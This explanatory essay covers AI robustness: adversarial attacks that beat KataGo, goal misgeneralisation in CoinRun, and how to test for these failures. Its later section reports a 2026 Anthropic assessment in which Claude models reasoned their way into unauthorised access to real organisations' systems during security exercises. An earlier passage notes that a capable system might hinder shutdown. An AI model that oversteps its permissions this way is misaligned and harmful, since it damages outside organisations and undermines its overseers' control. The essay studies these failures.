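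Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained networks purely to beat KataGo. Their threat model let the attacker evaluate KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights, and on the board it could only make legal moves. Training worked like this:

1. Start the attacker from random weights and have it play a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Train it only on its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
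3. When the attacker looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version or give KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. With an added rule against such passes, KataGo won all 1,000 games.

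They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a weakness that was much harder to remove. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

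| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps it resist the attack, although with only 50 games, the attacker's win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. This much search isn't a practical defence because it takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

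The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. A single rating per player cannot represent this loop, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

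Ordinary good play is much less effective against KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Even so, people in the game had thought that one win would be a success. The comparison is loose because the versions of KataGo differ, but the gap between needing a two-stone head start and giving KataGo nine stones is very large.

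Current Go programs may still have this weakness. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a champion who once lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that deliberately foolish play now beats the top programs, even with a nine-stone handicap. This is weak evidence because the report includes no game records and doesn't identify the program versions.

### How far the defences helped

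Robust Go systems should be easy to build, because an attacker can only make legal moves and skill at a competitive game should include resisting attack. Novices can also learn to avoid the ring trick once someone explains it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped working, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

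Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The first was this practice on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued. The second was nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was causing the weakness.

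| Defence | Search by the defended program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four of these attackers used some form of ring. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

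The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, an attacker trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Reaching the 42% in the table took 26% of the defended program's computing power.

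People recognise the different rings as the same trick and find them about equally easy to handle, whereas the networks seem to learn each variant separately. The transformer also failed, so the architecture is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training only through self-play, where the opponent has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents therefore puts no lower limit on how badly it can do. Let $u(\sigma)$ be a program's chance of beating opponent $\sigma$, and let $P$ be the mix of opponents it normally meets. Then

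$$\min_\sigma u(\sigma)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\sigma\sim P}[u(\sigma)],$$

and the gap can be almost as wide as the scale. If one opponent in 10,000 knows a trick that always works, a program that beats everyone else wins 99.99% of its games and has a worst case of zero. The average is also a poor forecast, because once a trick is public and winning is worth something, more opponents will use it.

### When ability carries over and the aim does not

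KataGo was still choosing moves to win, but it failed because it misevaluated the position. A system can also fail in an unfamiliar situation while its abilities remain intact.

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) considers systems that have learned an objective that may differ from the one they were trained on. In a new situation, such a system may break, or it may competently pursue the wrong objective. Both outcomes score badly on the intended objective, so a single accuracy or reward score under distribution shift can't distinguish them. Mikulik instead proposes two dimensions, one for whether capabilities carry over and one for whether the system's objective still matches the intended one.

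Suppose a robot learns to clear boxes from a warehouse where every box is rubbish, and its owner then moves it to a building where the boxes hold stock. If it can't find its way around the new building, it clears nothing. If its navigation carries over, it might throw out 200 boxes of stock in a night. It removes no rubbish in either case, so it scores zero on the intended task, but it does more damage if it can navigate.

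Mikulik concludes that for some systems we might prefer total incompetence to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, and that a capable enough system might even hinder attempts to shut it down. This preference makes sense when doing nothing is safe, but not for a car that can no longer drive competently on a motorway.

### The CoinRun experiment

Mikulik's post had no experiments, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported some in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system trained by reward keeps its capabilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward.

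Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

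The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended goal. The coin corresponds to a core feature here, and its position corresponds to a spurious one.

A goal of reaching the wall would explain the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. By contrast, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

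More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further training on the changed levels, without any reward information from those levels.

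These remedies are easy to apply once someone has noticed that the coin is always at the right-hand end. The 100,000 levels already varied in layout and difficulty, but none of that variation separated reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end. In a related maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

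### Can behaviour be divided into ability and aim?

In the replies to Mikulik's post, one reader questioned whether the two dimensions are separate. If the objective is "classify pandas accurately", an image classifier's error on an altered panda could count as either kind of failure. The discussion also drew on a theoretical result that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of planning method and goal. A planner that maximises a reward $R$ and one that minimises $-R$, for example, always choose the same actions. The reader saw little reason to prefer two dimensions to one if behaviour fits many combinations of ability and goal.

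Another participant answered that the result only rules out dividing behaviour without further assumptions, and that people usually have more information than the behaviour alone. When engineers write a robot's objective and its search gets stuck, they know the ability failed. They can also test how a trained model responds to a different prompt or a little fine-tuning. The passable wall in CoinRun provided this kind of evidence.

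This answer seems right in practice, although it makes the division depend on the assumptions. Langosco and colleagues state theirs openly in a formal test. For a path $\tau$ through an environment, they compare

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d).$$

The first quantity, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$, is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal $R$. The second is its probability if the system follows a fixed rule $d$ that turns each observation into an action. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each goal or rule. If reward is low but $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger on average than the second probability, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

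Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they had constructed on a 20 × 20 grid. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test works there because the only possible goals are the squares of the grid. They acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose for realistic goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. Mikulik's dimensions therefore still lack scores that work for large systems.

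### Skill without caution

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models' skills carried over from simulated systems to real ones, but the models did not act with suitable caution on the real systems.

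In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation, which suggested they were mistaken about the facts. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment. It found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, tending to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

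The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic re-ran models from points in the original records after changing the information they were given. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Clearer signs that the setting was real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this. A third model stopped by itself after concluding that the setting was real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

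These experiments provide the extra information requested in the reply to Mikulik's critic. A simple factual mistake doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour well, whereas a wrong assumption about permission explains much of Opus 4.7's.

This case somewhat resembles CoinRun. In a properly sealed exercise, completing the task and completing it without harming outsiders require the same actions, so success can't show which of the two a model has learned. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, so the resemblance is not an established explanation. The models also kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done. The analysis is Anthropic's own, although it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate as well.

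Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. None had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. In a later simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. It is unclear how far those rates apply to real settings, since the replication actually was a simulation.

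### Matching tests to use

Accuracy under distribution shift matters most when inputs drift and nobody is trying to cause errors. Inputs keep changing, so testers periodically need new samples from where the system is used. A wildlife classifier, for example, might need fresh labels each season and for every new group of cameras.

When someone gains from a system's failure, the system needs to be tested against attackers that adapt to its defences, because a defeated attacker can start winning again after more training, as happened with KataGo. It is also worth measuring how much computing power an attack needs. Tseng and colleagues count a Go program as more robust if it takes more computing power to beat, a measure that is still informative when every defence eventually fails.

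For new tasks, the relevant test is few-shot transfer, using the number of examples users will have and tasks as unfamiliar as theirs.

Many systems need more than one of these tests. A spam filter faces both changing language and senders who adapt to it, so a filter that does well on next month's ordinary mail may still fail against a determined spammer. A system that acts on its own also needs to be tested in situations that separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. Testers should record competence and outcome separately in these situations, because an agent that runs skilfully past the coin it was meant to collect needs a different remedy from one that falls into a pit.

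A useful report gives each result with its test conditions instead of averaging the results. For distribution shift, the conditions are the source and date of the data. For adversarial robustness, they are the threat model, the attackers' time and computing power, and whether the attackers adapted to the system. For few-shot transfer, they are the number of examples and the adaptation method.

The worst results, including those for subgroups, also belong in the report, because a good average can hide failures like the ones on chest X-rays. However, the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If a classifier is exactly 90% accurate at each of 20 cameras and a tester labels 100 photographs from each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 84%. Testing that camera again on new photographs shows whether the problem is real.

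Results that show no failures need the same care. An attacker that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of up to about 7%, and the result applies only to that attacker. If a report gives the number of attempts and lists the untested conditions, readers can judge whether the tests cover their own use.
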